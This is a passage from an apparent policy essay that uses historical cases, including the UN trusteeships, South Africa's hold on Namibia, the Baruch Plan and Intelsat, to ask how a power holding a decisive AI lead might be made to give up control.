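Japan's constitution may be unchanged because the Americans locked Japan in, or because the Japanese are content with it. Germany's postwar constitution, also written under occupation, had about 60 amendments by 2019, so occupation doesn't by itself prevent amendment. But Germany, unlike Japan, requires no referendum, and its constitution contains many details that Japan leaves to ordinary laws. Sakaiya (2026), in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era*, observes that Japanese voters broadly support stronger defence but do not share the ruling party's view that Article 9 needs amending. Reinterpretation of the existing text has largely given them the policy they want, and the Americans helped to start this in 1950, when MacArthur ordered the creation of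 a 75,000-man police reserve, the forerunner of the new army.

The Japanese are therefore free to change their constitution, but the Americans chose the text they start from and helped to make it hard to alter. An AI hegemon would likewise have to choose what safety rules to leave behind and how hard to make them to change. It could restore every country's sovereignty and withdraw its forces, and still leave AI systems enforcing rules that nobody could amend.

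## South West Africa and the United Nations trust territories

In Japan, the United States itself decided when to keep its promise to leave. After each world war, the victors put colonies taken from the losers under a different arrangement, in which one country ruled a territory on behalf of an international body and reported to it. Most of these trustees eventually left, but South Africa refused and ruled South West Africa, now Namibia, for more than 23 years after the United Nations dismissed it as trustee.

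### The League of Nations mandates

In 1919 several of the victors of the First World War wanted to annex the German colonies and Ottoman provinces that their armies had captured. President Woodrow Wilson objected, and they compromised on mandates, under which a country would govern a territory on behalf of the new League of Nations. *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations* described the peoples of these territories as "not yet able to stand by themselves". It called their well-being a "sacred trust of civilization" and entrusted their "tutelage" to "advanced nations".

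The League sorted the mandates into three classes. Class A, the only one with an end condition, covered former Ottoman lands such as Iraq and Syria, which the League provisionally recognized as independent nations that needed advice until they could stand alone. Class B covered most of Germany's African colonies, where the ruling country governed directly but had to suppress the slave trade and allow other League members to trade on equal terms. In class C, which covered South West Africa and Germany's Pacific islands, the ruling country could apply its own laws as if the territory were part of it. Jan Smuts, South Africa's prime minister, called this annexation in all but name.

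Every ruling country had to send the League an annual report, which a permanent commission of experts examined. The commission also read petitions from inhabitants, who had to send them through the government they were complaining about. It never visited a mandate. In 1922 South African forces bombed the Bondelswarts, a small community in South West Africa that had resisted a tax on dogs, and killed about a hundred people. The commission criticized South Africa but had no power to punish it. Japan left the League in 1935 and kept the islands it held under mandate.

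Iraq was the only mandate to become independent under the League's supervision, in 1932. Britain, which wanted to save money and had already secured air bases by treaty, assured the commission that Iraq was ready. The commission worried about Iraq's minorities but gave way. Less than a year later, the Iraqi army massacred Assyrian villagers. Britain had kept finding Egypt unready because it wanted to stay, and its reasons for finding Iraq ready were just as selfish. The commission could question Britain's judgment, but most of its information came from Britain.

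### Eleven trust territories

The United Nations replaced the mandates with trusteeships after 1945 and gave its supervisors more ways to find out what was happening in the territories. People could petition the new Trusteeship Council directly, and it sent a mission to each territory about every three years. Half the Council's members ran trust territories and half did not, so the trustees could not outvote the rest. All trustees also had to work towards "self-government or independence", which the League had required only for class A mandates.

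In 1954 a visiting mission suggested that Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, could govern itself within 20 to 25 years. Britain objected to any timetable. The following year Julius Nyerere, who led the independence movement, argued his case before the Council in New York. Tanganyika became independent in 1961, far sooner than even the mission had proposed.

In 1949 the UN General Assembly, in which every member country has a vote, decided that Italy would run its former colony of Italian Somaliland for ten years and then leave. Italy left in July 1960, a few months early. It had lost the Second World War and needed the Assembly's permission to return, so the Assembly could insist on a departure date before allowing it back.

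By 1975 ten of the eleven trusteeships had ended. The last was the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands, which the United States had taken from Japan. It was the only "strategic" trust territory, so the United States answered to the Security Council, where it had a veto. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. After fallout from one test burned people on the atolls, islanders petitioned the United Nations in 1954 to stop the testing, but it continued for four more years.

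Palau, the last part of this territory to leave, spent more than a decade negotiating with the United States. Its constitution required a 75 per cent vote to allow nuclear materials into the country, and an agreement that would let in American nuclear-armed ships repeatedly fell short of that threshold. In 1992 Palauans lowered it to a simple majority. A year later, 68 per cent voted for free association with the United States, according to *Palau Compact implementation urged*. Palau became independent on 1 October 1994, but the United States kept responsibility for its defence and the right to exclude other countries' forces. The Trusteeship Council suspended its work a month later.

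The United Nations' *International Trusteeship System* says all eleven territories became independent or voluntarily joined a neighbouring independent country. This slightly overstates the outcome. According to Wikipedia's *United Nations Trusteeship Council*, the Northern Mariana Islands, part of the Pacific territory, became an American commonwealth in 1986. In the British Cameroons, voters in 1961 could choose to join Nigeria or Cameroon, but not independence. The southern part joined Cameroon, and separatists have fought a war there since 2017.

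It is also hard to tell how much the supervision hastened independence. Britain left Tanganyika in 1961, but it also left Uganda in 1962 and Kenya in 1963, and neither had been a trust territory. European governments were giving up most of their colonies in these years. The Council probably made it harder for them to treat trust territories as an exception, and it gave people like Nyerere an audience. But it never had to remove a trustee determined to stay, because South Africa, the one country in that position, had refused to join the system.

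### South Africa refuses

South Africa captured South West Africa from Germany in 1915 and received it as a mandate in 1920. In 1946 it asked the General Assembly for permission to annex the territory. Its officials had consulted Africans there, mostly through chiefs and headmen, and reported that a large majority agreed. The Assembly refused on 14 December, the day it set up the Trusteeship Council, and asked South Africa to accept a trusteeship instead. It reasoned that the African inhabitants were not yet politically developed enough to express a considered opinion on annexation. Colonial rulers had usually used this argument to delay independence, but here the Assembly used it to block an annexation that would have ended the chance of independence for good.

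South Africa would not accept a trusteeship. It sent one annual report, in 1947. After the Trusteeship Council severely criticized the report, South Africa announced that it would send no more. In 1949 it gave the territory's white minority seats in the South African parliament. It stopped Herero leaders from travelling to the United Nations, so they sent Michael Scott, an Anglican priest, to speak for them.

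The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for a non-binding advisory opinion. In 1950 the Court replied that South Africa had no duty to accept a trusteeship, but that the mandate still existed, so South Africa had to report to the United Nations and could not change the territory's status alone. South Africa ignored the opinion. Ethiopia and Liberia then sought a binding judgment. In July 1966, after nearly six years, the judges split evenly and the Court's president used his casting vote to dismiss the case, on the ground that the two countries had no legal interest of their own in how South Africa treated the territory.

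That October the General Assembly voted by 114 to 2 to end the mandate. Quimbee's *Advisory Opinion on Namibia* explains that the Assembly considered South Africa to have breached the mandate through apartheid, its system of racial segregation and white rule. The Assembly created a council to govern the territory until independence, but South Africa refused to let the council in.

The Security Council asked the International Court of Justice for another opinion in 1970. In its *Advisory Opinion on the Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence* (1971), the Court held by 13 votes to 2 that South Africa's presence was illegal and that it had to withdraw its administration immediately. South Africa argued that the mandate had lapsed with the League and that it held the territory by conquest and long possession. The Court answered that a trustee that disowns its obligations cannot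 keep the rights that came with them. It also told other countries not to deal with South Africa in ways that implied its rule over the territory was lawful.

The Organization of African Unity's *Resolution on Namibia* (1971), which African leaders adopted in Addis Ababa that week, called for a special session of the Security Council "to discuss ways and means of enforcing" its decisions. But the United States, Britain and France vetoed mandatory sanctions over Namibia in 1975, 1976 and 1981. Britain also kept buying uranium from a Namibian mine, although the United Nations Council for Namibia had forbidden exports without its permission.

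### What moved South Africa

The South West Africa People's Organization (SWAPO), the main independence movement, had said it would fight if the Court did not help. Its first clash with South African police came in August 1966, five weeks after the Court dismissed the case. For years its fighters were too few to threaten South African rule. Civilians also resisted. Nine days after the 1971 opinion, the leaders of the two largest black Lutheran churches endorsed it in an open letter to South Africa's prime minister. That December, more than 13,000 contract workers went on strike.

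The war grew after Portugal's dictatorship fell in 1974 and Angola, Namibia's northern neighbour, became independent the next year. SWAPO could now keep bases across the border. South Africa invaded Angola in 1975 to stop a Marxist movement from taking power, and Cuba sent troops to defend the movement. South Africa withdrew in 1976 but returned repeatedly over the next twelve years to attack SWAPO and support Angolan rebels.

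In 1978 South Africa accepted, in principle, a Western plan for a ceasefire and elections under United Nations supervision, which the Security Council adopted as Resolution 435. South Africa then held its own election, which SWAPO boycotted, and found reasons to delay carrying out the plan. One reason was the presence of Cuban troops in Angola. South Africa would not leave Namibia until they left, and from 1981 it had the support of President Ronald Reagan's administration, which wanted their withdrawal to be part of any settlement. But Angola kept the Cubans in large part because of South African raids, so by continuing the war South Africa could help prevent its own condition from being met.

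Staying in Namibia became harder for South Africa to afford in the 1980s. Foreign banks refused to renew its loans in 1985, and the US Congress imposed sanctions over Reagan's veto in 1986. Both were reactions to apartheid at home more than to Namibia, but they left less money for a distant war. South Africa had also been under a mandatory arms embargo since 1977 and struggled to replace its ageing aircraft.

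In late 1987 and early 1988, South African troops and their Angolan allies fought Angolan and Cuban forces around the town of Cuito Cuanavale. People still argue about who won. South Africa destroyed much of an Angolan army but did not take the town, and Cuba then sent thousands more troops towards the Namibian border with better air cover than South Africa had. South Africa could have kept fighting, but many more white conscripts would have died.

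South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed their agreement in New York on 22 December 1988. The United States had mediated, and the Soviet Union, which wanted to spend less on the war, had encouraged the agreement. Implementation of Resolution 435 would begin on 1 April 1989, and Cuba's 50,000 troops would leave Angola in stages over 27 months. South Africa had to cut its force in Namibia to 1,500 within about three months. Because both sides withdrew in stages, each could stop if the other broke the agreement. South Africa could also tell its voters that it had got the Cubans out of Angola.

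The plan nearly failed on its first day, when SWAPO fighters crossed the border before most of the United Nations troops had arrived. With United Nations consent, South African units left their bases and killed more than 300 of the fighters. South Africa ran the election that November, but a United Nations representative had to be satisfied with each stage. South Africa later admitted that it had secretly paid SWAPO's opponents. SWAPO still won 57 per cent of the vote, but not the two-thirds of seats it needed to write the constitution alone. Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990.

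### What supervision could do without obedience

The United Nations could not make South Africa leave Namibia or stop it from extending apartheid there. South Africa was dividing the territory into ethnic homelands while diplomats discussed its legal status. For most of this time, the powers that could have put serious pressure on South Africa did not want to.

The United Nations did deny South Africa legal title to South West Africa. If the General Assembly had approved annexation in 1946, the territory would probably have become a fifth South African province, and other governments would have treated its future as South Africa's own business. South Africa had the power to annex it anyway but never formally did, and by the 1970s it was saying the territory would one day be independent.

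When Namibia became independent in 1990, South Africa kept Walvis Bay, the country's only deep-water port, although the Security Council wanted it to be part of Namibia. South Africa handed it over only in 1994, as apartheid was ending. It had a much better legal claim to the port than to the land around it, because Britain had annexed Walvis Bay in 1878 and later joined it to the Cape. That stronger claim may explain only part of the delay, since a good harbour is also worth keeping for its own sake.

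Supervision also meant that a detailed plan for elections and an outside body to judge them were ready when South Africa finally wanted to leave. Without Resolution 435, the negotiators in 1988 would have had to agree on both in the middle of a war.

Other countries could do the same with an AI hegemon. Before it gained its lead, they could put on record that emergency powers over AI would give it no lasting rights, and agree on how a handover would work. This would take little effort and might help if the hegemon had begun to find its position a burden. But South Africa needed foreign loans and aircraft, and it faced an army that a superpower had equipped. A hegemon with a decisive strategic advantage might need nothing from the countries that refused to recognize its title.

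### Unreadiness as a pretext

By 1960 most members of the United Nations no longer accepted the reasoning behind the sacred trust. That December the General Assembly passed Resolution 1514, the Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples, by 89 votes to none. Britain, France, the United States and South Africa were among the nine countries that abstained. The resolution declares that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying ...". It also calls for immediate steps to transfer all powers, without conditions, to the peoples of trust and other dependent territories.

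Some countries really were unprepared for independence, which is an obvious objection to the resolution. The Belgian Congo had become independent that June with fewer than 30 university graduates, and within two weeks its army had mutinied and its richest province had seceded. But Belgium had governed the Congo for 52 years and had chosen not to train Congolese administrators or officers. Another decade of the same rule might not have helped much. The resolution removes a ruler's incentive to keep people unready, though it also leads to some hasty departures.

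General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, but the Court has since treated this one as a statement of existing law. The resolution therefore rules out tutelage as a reason for an AI hegemon to stay, but it does not address a ruler's claim that danger requires it to stay.

### Occupation without a time limit

The Court considered the danger of temporary control becoming permanent in July 2024, when it gave an advisory opinion on Israel's presence in the West Bank, East Jerusalem and Gaza, which Israel had captured in the 1967 war. In the Oslo Accords of the 1990s, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization had agreed to five years of limited Palestinian self-rule while they negotiated a permanent settlement. The five years ended in 1999 without a settlement, and the interim arrangement stayed in place. Israel still has sole charge of more than 60 per cent of the West Bank, according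 to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* (2024). By 2023 about 465,000 Israeli settlers lived in the West Bank and 230,000 in East Jerusalem.

The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the legal consequences* (2024) starts from the principle that occupation is a temporary response to military necessity and never gives the occupier sovereignty. An occupier must therefore normally keep the local laws in force. It may use public land and forests and take what they produce, but it may not destroy them. The drafters of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 expected local authorities to be largely back in charge within a year of the end of fighting.

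But the Court found that an occupation does not become unlawful merely by lasting a long time, and that the occupier gains no extra powers by staying. An occupation is a continuing use of force, so whether the occupier may stay depends on other rules. The two that matter most here are the ban on acquiring territory by force and a people's right to self-determination, which an occupier cannot make subject to its own conditions.

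The Court found that Israel had broken both. It had built settlements, applied its own laws and taken land in ways that showed it meant to stay permanently, which amounted to annexing large parts of the territory. Security concerns could not justify annexation. The Court held, by eleven votes to four, that this sustained abuse of an occupier's position made Israel's presence itself unlawful, and that Israel must end it as rapidly as possible. The opinion does not cover Israel's conduct in Gaza in response to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

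Three of the four dissenters accepted most of the findings about Israel's conduct. Their *Joint opinion of Judges Tomka, Abraham and Aurescu* (2024) agreed that the settlements were unlawful and that Israel had annexed some of the territory. They thought the proper remedy was for Israel to end the annexation and return to being a lawful occupier. In their view, the rules on how an occupier behaves are separate from the rules on whether it may be there, and the majority had jumped from the first to the second. They found it especially odd to declare Israel's presence in Gaza unlawful because of settlements in the West Bank, since Israel had removed its settlers and ground troops from Gaza in 2005.

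These judges wrote that an occupier must leave as soon as its security no longer requires it to stay, but they doubted that Israel could safely withdraw without guarantees while Hamas denied its right to exist. They also distinguished Israel from South Africa, whose mandate the United Nations had ended before the Court ruled. The fourth dissenter, Sebutinde (2024), went further, arguing in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Sebutinde* that Israel had taken the territory in self-defence, had its own claims to it, and could settle the matter only through negotiation.

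The State of Israel (2023) had told the Court that the request was contrary to the agreed legal framework for the conflict. After the ruling, its foreign ministry called the opinion one-sided and not legally binding, in a statement published by Israel National News, and complained that the Court had ignored both the October attack and Israel's need to defend itself. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's answer rested on ownership, which has no end condition, unlike a security need that might one day end. JNS's *Top UN court tells Israel to end unlawful Judea, Samaria occupation* quotes him as saying, "The Jewish people are not occupiers in their own land".

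An AI hegemon would find the majority's test harder to evade than the dissenters', because the majority looked at the ruler's actions as well as its stated reasons. A hegemon that seized other countries' data centres for its own companies, or wrote its own laws permanently into the AI systems that policed everyone else, would be acting as if it meant to stay. Others could see this years before any handover was due. The test's weakness is that a ruler may do some of these things out of honest concern for safety, so outsiders would have to judge its motives.

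In September 2024 the General Assembly voted 124 to 14, with 43 abstentions, to demand that Israel end its presence in the occupied Palestinian territory within 12 months (United Nations, *Diverging on How Best to Resolve Crisis*, 2024). Israel was still there when the deadline passed.

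## The American nuclear monopoly and the Baruch Plan

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In June 1946 it offered to give them up once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. This is the closest case to the proposals for AI, because one country held a decisive new technology and promised to surrender its lead when the danger was under control. The Soviet Union rejected the terms and built its own bomb, so it is unknown whether the United States would have kept its promise.

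### The American offer

Some American officials doubted from the start that the monopoly would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the government's wartime science, expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no single nation could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons.

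In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, then its second-ranking official, to decide what the United States should propose. David Lilienthal chaired the committee's consultants, who included Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors. A plant that makes fuel for a power station does much of the same work as one that makes material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what its owner intended.

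The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Anyone else operating one would be breaking the rules, whatever the reason. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the seizure would warn the others, and they could respond by using the plants on theirs.

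The United States would hand over control in stages, first of raw materials, then of industrial plants, and finally of explosives. The report acknowledged that "our present hegemony" would disappear over a period of years. But the United States would not have to stop making bombs when the plan began, and if the plan collapsed halfway, the country would still have its bombs and factories. Barnard and colleagues left the order and timing of the stages to negotiation because they thought these might decide whether other countries accepted the system, but not whether it would work once in place.

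President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode's lessons for AI governance, Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He changed the plan to leave more mining and refining to private companies and to penalize countries that broke the rules.

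In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June, Baruch (1946) called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". He wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to give up their right to veto such action in atomic matters. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones after an adequate system of control was operating effectively.

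"Adequate" and "effective" could be interpreted as broadly as "stable government" had been in the Philippines. Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) gives a stricter version of the condition, in which the Authority would first have to be able to ensure that no other state could build a bomb. By that standard, a single hidden laboratory could have given the United States a reason to keep its weapons.

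### The Soviet reply

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and would destroy all existing ones within three months after it took effect. A committee would work on how to enforce the ban. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

| Question | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
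|---|---|---|
| What comes first? | A survey of the world's uranium and thorium | A ban on atomic weapons |
| When do the American bombs go? | After international controls are working | Within three months |
| Who runs the dangerous plants? | An international authority | National governments |
| Who punishes violators? | Other countries, with no veto | Their own governments, with the Security Council's veto intact |

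The Dutch delegate replied that countries had often broken earlier bans on weapons, as Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* reports. Gromyko thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. In Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, he said that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, and objected to being told to accept the American plan or have no agreement. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called the Soviet proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* and thought it obscured the basic issue of inspection.

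The Soviet position shifted a little in November 1946, when Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his personal files. But these bodies would work within the Security Council's system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### Who goes first

Gromyko's proposal would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The Americans had sent most of their soldiers home and were relying on the bomb to deter the much larger Soviet army in Europe. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Energy Department, gives this as the reason they would not disarm without adequate controls.

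Baruch's sequence of stages required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium and admit foreign inspectors while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets' only leverage was American ignorance of their research and their uranium. The United States was asking them to disclose both before it decided whether to stay in the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have left after the early stages with useful information, having given up very little.

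The two sides also risked different kinds of loss. A country that destroys its bombs can make more if it still has the plants and the engineers, but it can't make a rival forget the locations of secret factories it has revealed. The Soviets feared that inspectors would in effect choose targets for American bombers. The Americans could answer that rebuilding would help them only if they learned of a Soviet bomb in time, and that without inspection they probably wouldn't.

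When neither side will go first, they can sometimes take turns, as South Africa and Cuba did when they withdrew their troops in stages. Inspection is harder to divide into stages. Inspectors who search a country well enough to rule out hidden bomb factories will also find any that exist, so the first thorough search would have exposed most of the Soviets' secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any form of monitoring could have given the Americans enough information without seeming to the Soviets like a threat to their existence.

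Still, the Americans could have given up more in their first step. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the plan let them keep making bombs through most of the transition. They could have offered to stop production on the day the uranium survey began. They would have kept their existing bombs, and could have restarted production if the Soviets blocked the inspectors. This probably wouldn't have won Stalin over, but it would have been better evidence that they meant to carry out the whole plan.

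The plan had a second problem at the end of its schedule. Just before the last stage, the Authority would have controlled the Soviet atomic industry while the United States still had the only bombs. The United States would already have got what it wanted. A 2026 forum post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, calls the American offer to disarm eventually a "pinky promise". This is a bit harsh, since a treaty would have set out the stages, and the Authority's plants in other countries would have given those countries some way to respond. But the plants would have balanced American power only after the handover was complete, so nobody could have forced the United States to carry out the final stage.

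### Who would have judged each stage

Baruch's speech left this question open. He said only that the Authority's charter should either fix the stages or lay down a way of moving from one to the next. In its letter accompanying the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Acheson's committee had reserved for the American government the decision of when to stop making bombs.

Baruch gave a fuller answer in December 1946. *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (Gromyko, 1946) contains the text of Baruch's new proposals, which Gromyko sent to Moscow. Under them, the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission would decide when each stage was complete and the next should begin. On paper, this was a large improvement on the arrangement in Egypt, where Britain judged its own readiness to leave.

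The UN Atomic Energy Commission had twelve members, most of them friendly to the United States. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that the United States would in practice control any international body in charge of atomic energy. The Americans worried about the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any finding against itself. Each side accepted an outside judge only where it expected to win, and in 1946 there were few countries that both would have trusted to decide.

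Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto over punishment, which probably mattered less. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the voting rules were. Baruch found it hard to compromise because he had told the American public that the veto issue was essential.

### The vote and the Soviet bomb

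The commission voted on its report, which contained Baruch's main proposals, on 30 December 1946. According to *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, a cable home, Poland tried to stall, and Australia suggested that the Soviet Union and Poland abstain instead of voting no. Both abstained, and the report passed by ten votes to none, according to a newspaper article from that day (Kihss, 1946). The report went to the Security Council the next day, where the Soviet Union could veto it. By early 1947 the plan had failed, although the General Assembly endorsed it by 40 votes to 6 in November 1948, according to a declassified American chronology published by ICAAD.

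The American arsenal was tiny while the diplomats were arguing about it. According to declassified government figures, it held 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe give a different count for the first winter, around 7 in January 1946. The numbers were so secret that a war plan from that month assumed there were 196. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were.

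The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about a year later than Bush and Conant had predicted, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years. He thought they lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium, most of which he was secretly trying to buy up. Because he controlled the secret information, he could tell people who disagreed that they didn't know the facts. His forecast made compromise less attractive, since an official who expects twenty years of monopoly has little reason to make concessions for a treaty. Officials who believed Bush and Conant would have had a reason to offer better terms in 1946, while the United States still had its monopoly.

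### Was the offer sincere?

The people who devised the plan seem to have been sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants believed it could work. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's 1970s study *The Baruch Plan* calls the plan "an early, serious attempt" to control atomic weapons. A government that wanted only to keep its monopoly could also have avoided publishing a detailed scheme for ending it.

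Historians are more critical of the people who took over the plan. Shane Maddock regards Baruch's version as an "obvious propaganda ploy". Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko stress how much the American negotiators wanted the Soviet Union blamed if the talks failed. Gregg Herken's history, on which Zaidi and Dafoe rely most, suggests mixed motives, including Baruch's vanity and a wish to protect the United States if the Soviets cheated. Most historians think Baruch made little effort to reach a deal because he preferred no deal to a weaker one. He expected the United States to stay ahead for decades without a deal.

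In early 1946 Truman was interested enough to let the plan go forward, but by mid-year he had decided that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. He refused to give up American weapons without guarantees against a Soviet bomb, as Los Alamos National Laboratory recounts. On 1 July, 17 days after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded a bomb at Bikini Atoll in front of invited foreign observers, including Soviets.

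These accounts are more compatible than they seem. The United States was probably willing to give up its bombs under conditions that would have made it very safe, but unwilling to take much risk to create those conditions. To the Soviets, this would have looked the same as insincerity. They were no more willing themselves. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. A more generous American offer would therefore probably have failed too, though this doesn't show that the actual offer was sincere.

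American aims had also gone beyond safety. In July 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted the Soviet Union to liberalize its government before the United States would cooperate on the bomb. This demand concerned how another country governed itself, much like the standards trustees used to set for their wards. By September he had decided the Soviets would never agree and the bomb was too dangerous to wait for them, so he dropped the demand just before he retired.

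### Why the United States did not use force

The United States could have tried to stop the Soviet nuclear programme with threats or bombing instead of bargaining. Several American generals favoured this, including Curtis LeMay, who later led the country's nuclear bombers. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Even Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for lasting peace.

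Although the United States had the only atomic bombs in the world, it did not have a decisive strategic advantage. It had few bombs and had trouble assembling and delivering them, and its planners did not know where many of the Soviet plants were. A strike would probably have led to a general war in which millions of people would have died and the Soviet Union, which still had about 175 divisions, could have overrun much of Europe.

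Many officials also saw no need to hurry. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and some policymakers opposed spending money on equipment to detect a Soviet test. The United States showed little restraint by not attacking if its government believed it could wait for years.

Restraint was also part of the reason the United States didn't attack. Americans were tired of war, and some policymakers thought that an unprovoked attack would betray the country's principles. The best evidence of this restraint comes from after the monopoly ended, when the United States had far more bombs and the Soviet Union still had only a few. Support for a preventive war was growing, but Acheson, by then secretary of state, was among those who opposed it. In September 1950 the air force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that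 he could destroy the Soviet atomic plants in a week if ordered to. But a war would have brought terrible losses in 1950 too, so this evidence doesn't show what the United States would have done if it could have disarmed the Soviet Union with few losses.

An AI hegemon might be able to do that, if the believers in a decisive strategic advantage are right. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing close parallels from a single case. They note that private companies build most AI and that outsiders would find it harder to verify. They also note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, while they see no obvious point at which better AI would stop being useful. Each of these differences would make a staged handover harder to arrange. The last also gives the leader more reason to delay the final stage, because the leader would be giving up an advantage that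 was still growing in value.

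## Intelsat and the proposal to copy it for AI

The Baruch Plan failed before the United States had to give anything up, but the United States did later give up control of a new and much less dangerous technology, communications satellites. Intelsat, the consortium that owned the first global satellite network, began in 1964 under a temporary agreement that gave an American company most of the votes and required the members to negotiate a replacement. The replacement took effect in 1973, and the United States lost its majority. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, has proposed that governments build advanced AI under a similar arrangement.

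### A majority for Comsat

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President John Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. The country was already ahead in communications satellites, so a global network could bring a quick success. It would also spread American influence in developing countries. Officials feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private system only for rich countries, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company with three directors chosen by the president.

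European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They bargained as a bloc instead, and the United States brought in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted temporary American control in return for new talks later, when they would be stronger. The American negotiators expected to have to agree to new talks and tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

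The interim agreement opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964. It gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the costs (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). Comsat had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4 per cent, and France and West Germany 6.1 per cent each. MacAskill and Hadshar give the American share as 60.1 per cent, apparently by swapping two digits. Later members could receive at most a combined 17 per cent, and existing members' shares would shrink proportionally to make room, so Comsat's share could never fall below about 50.6 per cent.

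Comsat could win any ordinary vote alone, as long as enough other members attended. For fourteen kinds of important decision, such as the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, it also needed 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members. If the members could not agree within 60 days, this requirement fell to 8.5 points for some urgent matters. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points between them, so with their support the United States could then go ahead without any European votes. The other members could not pass anything without Comsat, which also managed the satellites.

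The agreement set out how the members would replace it. Their governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the American government had to call a conference within three months of the report. The members would then "seek to ensure" that a new agreement took effect by 1 January 1970. If they missed that date, the interim agreement would stay in force until they replaced it. The committee could also recommend keeping the interim arrangements permanently. The United States had promised to negotiate but not to accept a smaller share.

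### Twenty-seven months of talks

The conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969, on schedule. The head of the American delegation thought one meeting would be enough, but the talks took 27 months, as Abbott Washburn, who later led the delegation, recalls in Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). Intelsat grew from 69 to 79 members during the talks, and most of them wanted an international organisation instead of one that Comsat ran. The Europeans also wanted the right to launch satellites for their own region, while the United States wanted a single global system.

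Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970, and the delegates agreed on a text in May 1971. In December 1972 Nixon welcomed the last approvals the agreement needed (*Statement on Receiving Necessary Ratifications*, 1972). The agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, and by then the United States had kept its majority for three years past the target date.

| | Interim agreement, from 1964 | Definitive agreement, from 1973 |
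|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | 61% at first, and never below about 50.6% | In proportion to use of the satellites, up to 40% |
| Can the United States pass ordinary business alone? | Yes | No |
| Can it block important decisions alone? | Yes | No |
| Who manages the satellites? | Comsat | Comsat on contract until 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Can members set up separate systems? | No | Yes, after consulting Intelsat |

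The 40 per cent limit applied on the new board of governors. If American use of the satellites would have earned more votes than that, the excess was divided equally among the other governors. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981), an important decision normally needed two-thirds of the votes, a majority the United States could still block. But the board could also pass a decision if no more than three governors failed to support it, however many votes they held. The United States therefore needed three other governors on its side to block a decision. An assembly in which every country had one vote sat above the board.

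### Why the United States gave up its majority

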